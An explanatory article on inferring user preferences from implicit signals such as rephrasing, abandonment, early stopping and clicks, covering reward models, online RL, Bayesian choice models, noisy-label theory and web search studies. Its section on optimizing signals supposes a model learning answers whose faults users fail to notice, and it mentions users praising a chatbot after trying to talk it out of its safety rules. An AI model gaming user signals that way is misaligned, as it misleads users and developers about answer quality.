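# Inferring preferences from implicit user signals: reformulation, continuation and early termination, and how reliable they are

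## How user behaviour is read as a preference

An implicit signal is something people do while using a search engine, recommender system or chatbot that developers treat as evidence of what those people think of the output, although nobody asked them to rate it. Developers use these signals to measure how well a product works and to train its model.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and gets one. Whatever the user does next is usually read as a sign of their preference, but it has at least one other possible cause.

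| What the user does | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again in other words (reformulation) | The recipe missed the point | The first request was vague, and the answer helped the user see what to ask for |
| Adds a condition: "make it vegan" | The recipe fell short | The recipe suited the request as it stood, and the condition is new |
| Says "thanks" | The user is satisfied | The user is polite and has not cooked anything yet |
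| Asks a further question (continuation) | The answer was good enough to build on | The answer left out a step |
| Asks for another answer to the same message (retry) | The recipe was bad | The user wants two recipes to choose from |
| Stops the answer midway (early termination) | The answer was going wrong | The list of ingredients was all the user needed |
| Leaves without another word (abandonment) | The user gave up | The user is in the kitchen, cooking (researchers call this good abandonment) |

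Industry has worked with implicit signals for years. In *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, Park, Li and colleagues (2020) describe signs that a user is dissatisfied with a conversational assistant such as Amazon's Alexa: the user cancels, talks over the reply, leaves before the exchange is complete, rephrases, or opens the next request with "no" or "I said".

The cases in the right-hand column also occur in practice. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found the vegan pasta problem in real chat logs. It then used a language model to judge, for a large set of complaints and corrections, whether each would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% would, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of a sample of its judgements. Praise can also mislead. *User Feedback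 in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined the requests that preceded compliments on one public chatbot site and found that many were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, by users who then praised the model to keep it going.

A confound is anything other than the quality of the output that changes the signal. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of messages that Google developers sent to a coding assistant, names personality and stress as two examples. Another arose when developers pasted error messages into the chat and the study's software misclassified the error text as user anger.

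### Implicit signals and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a rating, a vote or a survey answer that a person gives to express a judgment. On a chatbot it is usually a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Researchers disagree about whether typed corrections are also explicit. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts them as explicit, along with ratings, and keeps "implicit" for clicks, skips and the time a person spends on an item. Liu and colleagues, like most who work with chat logs, call a typed correction such as "no, without cheese" implicit, because the user writes it to get a better answer rather than to give feedback.

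Implicit signals are attractive mainly because so few people rate anything. In the Google data, 372 developers exchanged some 36,000 turns with the assistant over nine weeks and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues found positive or negative sentiment in the wording of about 8%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users gave thumbs ratings to under 2% of the reports its literature tools produced. Users clicked links in at least 15% of the reports from one tool, and those who clicked were more likely to return than those who gave a thumbs-up, so the study used clicks as its measure of success. Rating rates vary with the product. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), on a system that writes long answers from scientific papers, counts 2,433 thumbs ratings for 30,200 questions, or roughly eight per hundred.

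The ratings that users do give are also an unrepresentative sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, cautions that people may mostly rate notably good or bad answers, leaving ordinary ones underrepresented.

Implicit signals are also easier to collect than the alternatives. *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, a 2003 survey by Kelly and Teevan, reports that observing users yields a lot of data with no effort on their part, but that researchers generally thought it less accurate than asking them. Replacing users with paid annotators is difficult because, as Park and colleagues point out, a voice assistant needs several layers of annotation for each request, and the annotation guidelines may no longer match what users expect. A developer who does without people altogether has to simulate them. *Improving Composer through real-time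 RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the coding agent made by Cursor, an AI code editor company, and reports that the computer the agent works on is much easier to simulate than the person who directs it.

Implicit signals are plentiful in that every answer is followed by some user behaviour, even if only silence, but less of that behaviour contains a recognizable judgment. About nine in ten of the turns that Nam's team could score were neutral.

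### From a log to a trained model

Inferring preferences starts with a log, a time-stamped record of what the system produced and what the user did. A rule or a classifier then uses the log to label the system's answers. A rule is a fixed test, such as "if the user cancels within two seconds, count a failure". A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, and today it is often a general-purpose language model with written instructions. The label applies to the answer that came before the user's action, so an angry fourth message counts against the third answer.

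Nam and colleagues' method shows how much judgment this step requires. Their classifier gave each message one of five grades, which they converted to numbers from −1 (extremely negative) to 1 (extremely positive). Because of the error messages, they added a second pass that extracted the human-written part of any message graded negative and regraded it. When two of the researchers labelled 50 messages per category by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for negative messages (85%) and lowest for positive ones (69%).

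Developers can then use the labels to change the model in several ways, most of which involve fine-tuning. This means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output). The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to imitate answers with good labels.

A reward model is a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like the answer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score high, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models are usually given only text. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) adds the mouse movements and gaze, recorded by webcam, of 59 paid online workers who put 1,336 questions to language models. These signals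 raised the reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%, so it was still wrong more than a third of the time, and few chatbot users would leave a webcam on to provide gaze data.

A preference pair is two answers to the same request, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model, by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. These pairs are hard to get from ordinary logs. The answers before and after a complaint can serve as the worse and better answers, unless the user added a condition in between, in which case they are answers to different requests. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

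A direct update skips the intermediate model and lets the behaviour itself set the reward. Cursor's autocompletion feature, Tab, is a clear case, because the user either accepts a suggestion or does not. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

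0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. A model that maximizes this reward will therefore stay silent whenever it expects fewer than one acceptance in four. The training itself uses the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)],

where s is the state of the user's code, a the model's action, π the probability that a model with weights θ takes that action, and R the reward. In words: shift the weights so that actions become more probable in proportion to the reward they earned. The formula holds only for actions of the current model, so Cursor must put each new version in front of users before it can take the next step, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

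The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures refer to the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit is fewer interruptions. The simplified reward still gives the full 0.75 for a suggestion that a developer accepts and deletes a minute later.

A typed reply has no ready-made numerical signal, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains directly on follow-up messages, without asking anyone to rank answers.

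### Measuring agreement and improvement

Companies usually check a new version with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or the new version over the same period and compare what the two groups do. Random assignment rules out differences between the groups as the explanation for a result, but it does not show which feature of the new version caused it. In the A/B test that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13% and the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%. The delay before a response also fell by 10.3%, so users may have complained less partly because they waited less.

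Researchers without a live product often use an LLM judge, a language model with instructions to score an answer or to pick the better of two. A judge needs checking against people, and the usual statistic for that is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

with p_o the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. The correction matters when one category dominates. Two raters who each call 90% of messages neutral without reading them will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. When Liu and colleagues had two people label the same conversations, kappa was 0.74 for a choice between positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 for six finer categories. The LLM judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used to decide whether a revised answer had dealt with the user's complaint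 reached 0.81 against human annotators where the researchers had planted the error themselves. On real conversations it reached 0.24, which is little better than chance.

Balanced accuracy accounts for the same imbalance when evaluating classifiers. It is the share of correct labels within each category, averaged over the categories. If 8 messages in 100 contain a judgment and a classifier labels all 100 neutral, its plain accuracy is 92% and its balanced accuracy is 50%.

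### From web search to coding agents

The idea grew out of information retrieval, where early systems asked searchers to mark relevant documents, but searchers saw little reason to do so. In the 1990s researchers began to observe users' behaviour instead. In a 1994 experiment summarized by Kelly and Teevan, Morita and Shinoda had eight people read and rate about 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks. Selecting articles that were read for more than 20 seconds identified 30% of the interesting ones, and 70% of the articles selected were interesting. Saving or copying an article seems a stronger sign, but it was unrelated to interest. Web search later produced clicks in enormous numbers. In 2007, Joachims, Granka and colleagues compared clicks with human relevance judgments in *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* and judged them "informative but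 biased". Recommender systems used purchases, browsing histories and skips in the same way.

Voice assistants produced few clicks, so researchers turned to what people said next, especially when they retried a failed request. Chatbots provided more kinds of signal, since a single typed reply can contain thanks, a complaint, a correction and a new task. Public collections of conversations, such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, let researchers outside the companies study these replies. Coding agents have added another signal, whether users keep the code, and have shortened the time between collecting user responses and updating the model. By March 2026, Cursor could use these responses to produce a new version of Composer about every five hours.

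### Does the signal track satisfaction, and does it survive optimization?

A signal is useful for measuring satisfaction only if it correlates with satisfaction, and whether it appears to do so depends on how satisfaction is measured. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined assistants that guide people through recipes and DIY jobs. Users who started a task gave an average rating of 3.84, against 3.05 for those who did not, and those who finished one gave 4.17. Yet no single behaviour correlated strongly with the ratings. The ratings are also an unreliable measure of satisfaction. Outside annotators who read the dialogues agreed with one another in 80% of cases (κ = 0.59) but with the users' own ratings in only 61% (κ = 0.22), so a signal could match one measure well and the other badly. Neither measures correctness, since users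 can be annoyed by a right answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one.

Rewarding a model for a signal raises a separate difficulty, because the signal becomes a proxy that the model optimizes in place of user satisfaction, which nobody can observe. A fall in complaints may have meant better answers before the model was trained to reduce them, but afterwards it may also mean answers whose faults are harder to notice. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition needs evidence, which logs from before the training cannot provide.

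## What a signal can show in principle

Any rule that turns behaviour into a label assumes a model of the user, even if nobody has written the model down. For example, a developer who counts every cancelled reply as a failure assumes that people cancel bad replies and let good ones finish. Writing the model down lets the developer calculate how much a signal can show and when it will mislead.

### Behaviour as a choice

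Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give such models a common form. Their subject is robots that learn what people want from corrections, spoken instructions and use of the off switch, but the mathematics applies equally to software. A person chooses an option c from a set C of things they could have done. Each option leads to an outcome ψ(c), and the reward r measures how much the person wants that outcome. The person usually picks the best option but sometimes makes a mistake, most often when two options are close in value:

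P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. Economists and psychologists have long used the same formula for human choices.

An observer sees c and wants to know r. Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

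P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

A guess about what the person wants gains credibility in proportion to how probable it made the choice they actually took.

Early termination fits this form well. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it now and letting it finish, and a user watching a chatbot print an answer has the same choice. Suppose half of the answer is on the screen. Stopping is worth 0 to the user, and the other half is worth 2 if it is useful and −2 if it would waste the user's time. The observer considers these two cases equally likely. With β = 1, the formula gives a 12% chance that the user stops a useful answer and an 88% chance that they stop a useless one. Seeing the user stop therefore raises the probability that the rest was useless from 50% to 88%.

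If the user lets the answer run, the conclusion depends on what the observer thinks the user could have done, and at what cost.

| What the observer assumes | Probability that the rest was useful, given that the user let it run |
|---|---|
| The user could stop the answer at no cost | 88% |
| The user could stop it, at a cost of 1.5 in effort | 72% |
| The user had no stop button, or did not notice it | 50% |

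The log looks the same in all three cases. In the last one, the user could not stop the answer, so we can't tell what they thought of it from the fact that they let it run.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the observer may get the set of options wrong, because nobody sees it directly. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied the effects of this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they overlook a cheaper packet with more peanuts. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

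Freedman and colleagues also simulated people demonstrating routes to a robot in small grid worlds, and gave the robot a wrong list of the routes the person could have shown. The error often did no harm, and the median loss in the robot's performance was zero for every type of mismatch they tested. The worst cases arose when the two lists overlapped only in part and the best route was on the robot's list alone. The robot then inferred that the person had considered the best route and rejected it, and in the extreme case it inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences. An observer makes a similar mistake by inferring that a chatbot user prefers a mediocre answer, when the user settled for it because they didn't know the system could do better.

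Interpreting a complaint also requires an assumption about what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward or punish a robot based on how it performed relative to their expectations, so they model a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. By that reasoning, users who have come to expect more from a chatbot could complain more about answers of the same quality. Users also choose how to respond. Someone who closes the chat could have typed a correction instead, and may have decided that it was not worth the effort.

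### Why rephrasing need not rise as quality falls

Rephrasing costs effort, so a user will do it only if they expect enough in return. In the simplest version, which is again only an illustration, a user without a useful answer rephrases if

p · V > k,

where p is the chance that the new wording works, V the value of a good answer and k the cost of typing. If V is 10 and k is 2, the threshold is p = 2/10 = 0.2. A user who puts the chance at 50% expects a gain of 5 for a cost of 2 and tries again. One who puts it at 10% expects a gain of only 1 and gives up. A satisfied user has nothing left to gain and leaves as well.

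Under the choice formula with β = 1, the hopeful user leaves with a probability of 5%, the hopeless user with 73% and the satisfied user with 88%. Leaving is therefore good evidence that the user was not both dissatisfied and hopeful. But it hardly distinguishes satisfied users from hopeless ones, because satisfied users are only 1.2 times as likely to leave.

As a result, the rephrasing rate can fall while answers get worse. Let x be the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the user already has 10x of the possible value and could gain another 10(1 − x). Suppose also that users judge their chances by the answer they just received, so that p = x. They then rephrase if

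10x(1 − x) > 2,

which holds only for x between about 0.28 and 0.72. Above that range the answer is good enough, and below it another attempt looks pointless. If an update turned a mix of 70 good, 20 middling and 10 hopeless answers into 40, 15 and 45, rephrasing would drop from 20% to 15%, and a developer who read rephrasing as failure would record an improvement.

The result depends on how users judge their chances and on how much effort rephrasing takes. If users always thought another attempt had an even chance of working, they would rephrase whenever x was below 0.6, and more rephrasing would mean worse answers. In the example where p = x, halving the effort to 1 widens the range of x in which users rephrase to between 0.11 and 0.89, so an easier way to enter text can produce more rephrasing even if the answers stay the same.

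Real users' behaviour depends on more than the quality of the last output. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) defines a simulated user as a function that determines the next action from the task, the system, the user's characteristics and the history of the interaction, of which the last output's quality is only one part.

A log also does not record why a user did nothing. Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016) point out in *Bsmooth* that a system can observe how often users accept a default without comment, but not how many of them do so out of indifference, which the paper calls laziness. To estimate this, they needed explicit answers for comparison. They asked paid online workers what 62 search terms meant in a film database, for example whether "tom hanks" was a person or a character. Some workers chose freely, while others saw one option preselected.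 Preselecting the system's best guess raised the share of workers who chose it by 5.1 percentage points on average, and preselecting an option known to be wrong raised its share by 4.8 points. The effect varied widely between terms, and workers who are paid to answer may be less indifferent than ordinary users.

### How much one abandonment shows

Counts from real searches show the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports whether users clicked on anything after queries that trained judges classed as successes or failures.

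| | Abandoned | Clicked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed queries | 887 | 325 | 1,212 |
| Successful queries | 1,008 | 4,684 | 5,692 |
| All queries | 1,895 | 5,009 | 6,904 |

Users abandoned 73.2% of the failed queries and 17.7% of the successful ones, so abandonment was about 4.1 times as likely after a failure (the likelihood ratio). Even so, 1,008 of the 1,895 abandoned queries, or 53.2%, were successes, because successful queries were much more common than failed ones.

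Bayes' rule explains the difference. In its odds form it states that

odds of failure after the signal = odds of failure before it × likelihood ratio.

Before behaviour is considered, the odds of failure were 1,212 to 5,692, or 0.213. Multiplying by 4.13 gives 0.88, which corresponds to a probability of 46.8%. Abandonment was therefore informative, raising the probability of failure from 17.6% to 46.8%. The probability stayed below 50% because successes outnumbered failures by almost five to one, so more successes than failures were abandoned even though each failure was more likely to be. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect.

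With a likelihood ratio of 4.13, an abandoned query is more likely than not to have failed only if more than 19.5% of all queries fail. The share of abandonments that are failures would be 81% if half of all queries failed, but only 18% if 5% did. As a system improves, an abandoned query therefore becomes less likely to be a failure, so a rule that treats abandonment as failure may mislabel most of the queries it flags on a good product, even if it works on a poor one.

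Neither the 17.6% nor the 53.2% applies to ordinary traffic, because Hwang and colleagues deliberately included extra mobile and multi-query sessions, which are harder to interpret. The likelihood ratio may also differ in ordinary traffic if people abandon these sessions for different reasons than other sessions.

Developers can strengthen the inference by combining signals. In the model of Jeon and colleagues, the likelihoods of several signals multiply if the signals are independent given what the user wants. In the search data, a second independent signal as strong as abandonment would raise the probability of failure from 46.8% to 78%. But if the second signal only repeats the first, as closing the page soon after not clicking might, the probability stays at 46.8%. A user in a hurry can produce short visits, few clicks and no follow-up, and an observer who multiplies the likelihoods of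 all three will be far too confident.

### Random and systematic errors

A weak signal can still be useful in large numbers if its errors cancel out. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out when a model can learn from labels that are partly wrong. They assume that labels flip at random, with a probability that depends only on the true class. If ρ₊ is the rate at which successes are labeled "failure" and ρ₋ is the rate at which failures are labeled "success", then ρ₊ + ρ₋ must be below 1. At exactly 1, successes and failures would be equally likely to be labeled "failure", so the label would be worthless.

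The search data can illustrate this if a developer labels every abandoned query a failure and every clicked one a success. Then ρ₊ is 0.177 and ρ₋ is 0.268. If those rates held for every kind of query, the chance of a "success" label would follow from the true chance of success:

chance of a "success" label = 0.268 + 0.555 × true chance of success.

The line slopes upwards, so a query with a higher true chance of success also has a higher chance of getting the label, and a model trained on enough of these labels would still rank queries correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies the same theory to a problem in physics, notes that only the cut-off is hard to find. In this example, a classifier that accepts a query as successful when the label is more likely than not would accept any query with a true chance above 42%. To restore the intended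 cut-off of 50%, the developer would have to require a 54.5% chance of the label.

Natarajan and colleagues also show how to correct the training itself. A loss is the penalty that a model incurs for a prediction, and they replace the usual loss ℓ(t, y), for a prediction t and a label y, with

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − ρ₋ᵧ) ℓ(t, y) − ρᵧ ℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where y is + or −, and −y is the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true labels would have given. On artificial data, their methods classified more than 88% of cases correctly even after they had corrupted 40% of the labels.

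The correction requires more data. With the same error rates, a one-point gain in successful queries would change the abandonment rate by only 0.55 points, and an A/B test would need roughly 4.5 times as many queries to detect it. A search engine has enough queries to do this for its product as a whole, but perhaps not for each request. Gonçalves and Jagadish point out that many search terms are rare, so the few responses to each remain vulnerable to noise however large the log is.

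A developer must also know the error rates or find a substitute for them. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need to know these rates as the main practical obstacle to most such methods. Natarajan and colleagues suggest tuning the correction on held-out data instead.

The more serious problem is the assumption that the rates are fixed. *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins* (2021) states this as a requirement that the noisy label not depend on the item, given the true label. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) calls this "a very special case". User behaviour will often violate this assumption, because some faults are easier to notice than others.

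Suppose a chatbot can answer in two styles, and users complain about every error they notice. Of 100 confident answers, 30 are wrong, but users notice only 6 of the errors. Of 100 cautious answers, 20 are wrong, and users notice all 20 because the hedges show them where to check. The confident style makes more errors but receives fewer complaints. Collecting more conversations would only make the developer surer of the wrong ranking. Correcting for the average rate at which users notice errors would not fix the ranking either. Users notice 26 of the 50 errors, or 52%, and dividing each style's complaints by 0.52 gives estimates of 11.5 errors for the confident style and 38.5 for the cautious one.

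Software that classifies user messages can introduce the same kind of error. For example, the error messages that Nam's software misclassified as anger would mostly come from debugging conversations, so the mistakes would not cancel out over the whole log.

Developers can correct systematic errors in a signal if they know what the errors depend on and can measure the rate for each case. With complaint rates of 0.2 and 1 for the two styles, 6 complaints imply 30 errors and 20 complaints imply 20. Recommender systems use a related method, propensity weighting, because users can only click on what they have seen. Developers can't make such an adjustment for a fault that users never notice unless somebody checks the answers independently.

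### When more use means less benefit

The calculations so far assume that, apart from mistakes, people act on what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop that assumption. They compare a media platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest would have preferred to stop.

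In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user views a series of items, such as videos. Part of the user is impulsive: with probability p, which they call the content's moreishness, an item makes the user go on to the next one without thinking. The other part looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all. It gains v̄ on average from each item while it is still interested, and its interest continues after each item with probability q. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which is worth W.

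A session then has two phases. The user wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items, each with a net benefit of v̄ − W. After that the user has had enough, but impulse keeps them for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The expected benefit S and session length T are therefore

E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. An example with v̄ = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 shows the consequences.

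| Moreishness p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady progress until the user suddenly quit. The longest possible session, 15 items at p = 10/11, gives the user no net benefit. Session length cannot reveal the problem earlier, because better content also lengthens sessions. If p is 0 and q rises to 8/9, the user again views nine items, but the benefit is 18 rather than 6.

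Moreishness is not always harmful, since gripping content may also be more valuable. If an item's value in this example rises with p, so that v̄ = 3 + p, the benefit rises from 10 to a peak of about 11.5 at p ≈ 0.55, then falls to zero at p ≈ 0.94. Up to that peak, users are happier when sessions are longer.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the content that maximizes session length can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it keeps users interested for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This can happen even when users have no trouble with self-control. A chatbot could have the same effect by leaving a step out of an answer, so that the user has to ask again. If no content is very moreish and all of it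 has roughly equal value, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing benefit to users.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Items are independent draws from an unchanging mix, users form no habits, and users know in advance what a visit is worth to them, including the time they will waste. Without that foresight, they might keep returning to a platform that makes them worse off. In the model, only the forward-looking part's preferences count as real, so an unplanned evening of videos is a loss by definition, which not everyone would accept. The model is also theoretical, with no measurements of how moreish any actual platform is.

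The model also describes feeds better than conversations. In an extension where users must pick the next video themselves, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose interrupts the impulse to keep watching, although an attractive thumbnail can revive it. Typing a message may interrupt the impulse to continue a conversation in the same way, and suggested follow-up questions may revive it.

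A platform can find out which situation it is in by collecting other data. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, moreishness is a likely cause. If users leave as soon as the platform suggests a break, they probably had little interest in staying. Surveys can measure the effect more directly. If users in the example watch nine videos but say they wanted to watch five, the excess is four, and setting p/(1 − p) equal to 4 gives p = 0.8. Surveys yield far less data than logs, so Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to decide how far to rely on engagement, not to replace it.

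## Web search studies that check behaviour against human judgments

Calculations like those above need error rates, such as how often users abandon a failed search. A log alone isn't enough to estimate these rates, because someone has to judge independently whether each search worked. Web search researchers have collected such judgments for about twenty years, sometimes from the searchers themselves but more often from people who later examine the results or a record of the search.

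### Why clicks give comparisons rather than grades

Users can only choose among results they have seen, so Joachims and colleagues recorded where people looked as well as where they clicked. They asked Cornell University students to use Google to answer ten questions, such as which mountain in New York is the tallest. The first round had 34 students. In the second, 22 students received one of three versions of each results page: Google's own ranking, the same ranking with the top two results swapped, or the whole page in reverse order. None of them suspected manipulation. Five judges who had not taken part then ranked the results by relevance to the question.

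The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That would make sense if the first result was usually better, which can be checked against the judges' rankings. In the second round, when the first result was better, students who clicked only one of the two chose it 34 times out of 36. When the second was better, they chose it only 9 times out of 24. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias because they suspect that users rely on the search engine to put the best result first.

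Clicks also depended on the rest of the page. On reversed pages, where the best results were at the bottom, students clicked less relevant results, with an average relevance rank of 2.45 compared with 2.10 on normal pages (1 is the most relevant). To judge a result's relevance from a click, a developer would have to know how much the user trusted the search engine and how good the other results were, and both are hard to measure.

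Comparing two results on the same page largely avoids these problems. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and fifth results. People mostly read from the top down, and students who clicked the third result had looked at the second beforehand in 83% of cases. The user therefore probably saw the second result and passed over it. In general, if the user clicked result i, the rule infers

relevance(i) > relevance(j) for every unclicked result j above i.

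In the example, the clicks imply a preference for the third result over the second, and for the fifth over both the second and the fourth. They imply no preference involving the first result, which the user may have clicked only because of its position. The rule counts a click only when the user skipped a higher-ranked result, so trust in the ranking alone can't produce a comparison.

In the first round, these comparisons matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges who both had a preference agreed 89.5% of the time. Reversing the order of the results did not make the rule significantly less accurate. However, the students were young and experienced with search engines, and Joachims and colleagues caution that less proficient users may behave differently.

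### Query chains

Comparisons within one page can't help if the page contains nothing useful. About 40% of the queries in the second round received no click, but the students kept searching, using 2.2 queries per question on average. Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*, call a series of queries with the same aim a query chain, and use the later queries to learn about the earlier ones. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result was probably what they wanted the first time, even if it doesn't contain the letters "oed".

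The possible rules for extracting comparisons vary widely in accuracy. The figures below are for the second round, with judges who saw the full web pages rather than Google's short descriptions.

| Inferred preference | Agreement with judges |
|---|---|
| A clicked result over an unclicked one above it | 78.2% (± 5.6) |
| A clicked result over the unclicked one just below it | 67.4% (± 8.2) |
| A result clicked after a reformulation over the top two results of an earlier query that received no clicks | 84.5% (± 6.1) |
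| A result clicked after a reformulation over results that the user skipped in an earlier query that did receive a click | 68.0% (± 8.4) |
| The top result of a later query over the top result of an earlier one, regardless of clicks | 69.4% (± 7.9) |
| One judge's preference, checked against another judge | 86.4% |

The 67.4% in the second row is only slightly higher than the score a user could get without judging the results at all. Google's ranking is usually right, so a user who always clicked the first result would score 62.4% by this rule in the first round.

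The most accurate rule agrees with human judges almost as often as they agree with each other. It applies when a user reformulates a query without having clicked any result. When Radlinski and Joachims applied a similar rule to chains in which the earlier query had received a click, accuracy fell to 67.7%. Reformulating without a click is therefore stronger evidence against the earlier results than reformulating after one.

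In *Evaluating the Robustness of Learning from Implicit Feedback* (2005), Radlinski and Joachims used the same judgments to test whether later queries work better. Where a judge strictly preferred the top result of one query in a chain to that of another, the later query had the better result 70% of the time. The search engine had not improved between the two queries, but the students had learned from the first results how to word the next attempt, for instance by seeing that a term was ambiguous. A developer who assumed that the answer after a reformulation is always better would be wrong in about three of ten such comparisons. Where the assumption was right, the improvement would be partly due to the new wording. Joachims and colleagues advise against using this rule to train a search engine, because its output depends heavily on how well the existing ranking works.

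Radlinski and Joachims also trained a ranking on query chains and tried it on the Cornell University library's search engine. The log did not mark where one chain ended and the next began, so they assumed that queries from the same internet address within half an hour belonged to the same chain. This assumption was correct for 91.6% of the query pairs they had labelled by hand. They obtained 120,134 comparisons from 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks, more than 60% of them from the rules that use query chains.

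Nearly all of these comparisons favoured a lower-ranked result over a higher-ranked one, because a user who skips a result and clicks one further down produces that preference. A model could therefore have satisfied most of its training data by reversing the original ranking. Radlinski and Joachims prevented this by requiring the model to give positive weight to a high original rank.

To test the new ranking, they merged its results with the old one's into a single list, giving neither a better position on average, and counted which ranking's results received more clicks. The new ranking won on 32% of some 1,200 queries and the old one on 20%, with no difference on the rest. It also beat a model trained without query chains, by 17% to 13%. Training on clicks and reformulations therefore led to more clicks in a fair comparison, but no judges took part, so this is weaker evidence than better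 judged relevance would have been.

A simulation in the second of the two papers suggests that this kind of learning works despite many errors. Radlinski and Joachims varied how badly simulated users misjudged results before clicking, so that between 5% and 48% of the comparisons were wrong. The ranking improved at every error rate, though more slowly at the higher ones. But the simulated errors were mostly random, so the simulation provides little evidence about faults that real users consistently overlook.

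### Failed searches and widening searches

The students in these experiments were answering set questions, so a second query usually meant that they had not found the answer yet. Ordinary users may search again because the first search went well. Aloteibi and Clark (2020), in *Learning to Personalize for Web Search Sessions*, point out that a reformulation can mean either that the user is struggling or that they have succeeded with one part of a topic and are moving to the next.

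In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) examined a week of search logs from many users for signs that separate the two cases. For each pair of consecutive queries by the same person, they noted whether the two shared a significant word and whether the second came within five minutes of the first. As a rough indicator of success, they used clicks on the first query's results that were followed by at least 30 seconds without further search activity. The table gives the rate of these long clicks relative to the average for all pairs.

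| | Next query within five minutes | Next query after more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries share a word | 30% below average | 40% above average |
| Queries share no word | 20% above average | 1% below average |

So the same overlap in wording has opposite meanings depending on the timing. A user who searches for "la map", wanting Louisiana, and gets Los Angeles will quickly try "Louisiana map". Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids" may read for a while and then look for "easy snowman christmas crafts". That query also shares words with the first, but it follows a successful search. Part of the pattern arises simply because a user who searches again quickly has less time for a long click. But that can't explain why quick pairs without a shared word had more long clicks than average.

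This comparison can't establish which users were satisfied, since both sides of it are behaviour. Hassan and colleagues therefore also used queries labelled as successes or failures. They found that a similar query soon after the first, such as within five minutes, indicates dissatisfaction. A model that used only the relation between the two queries predicted satisfaction better than models based on clicks, and a model that combined the two worked best.

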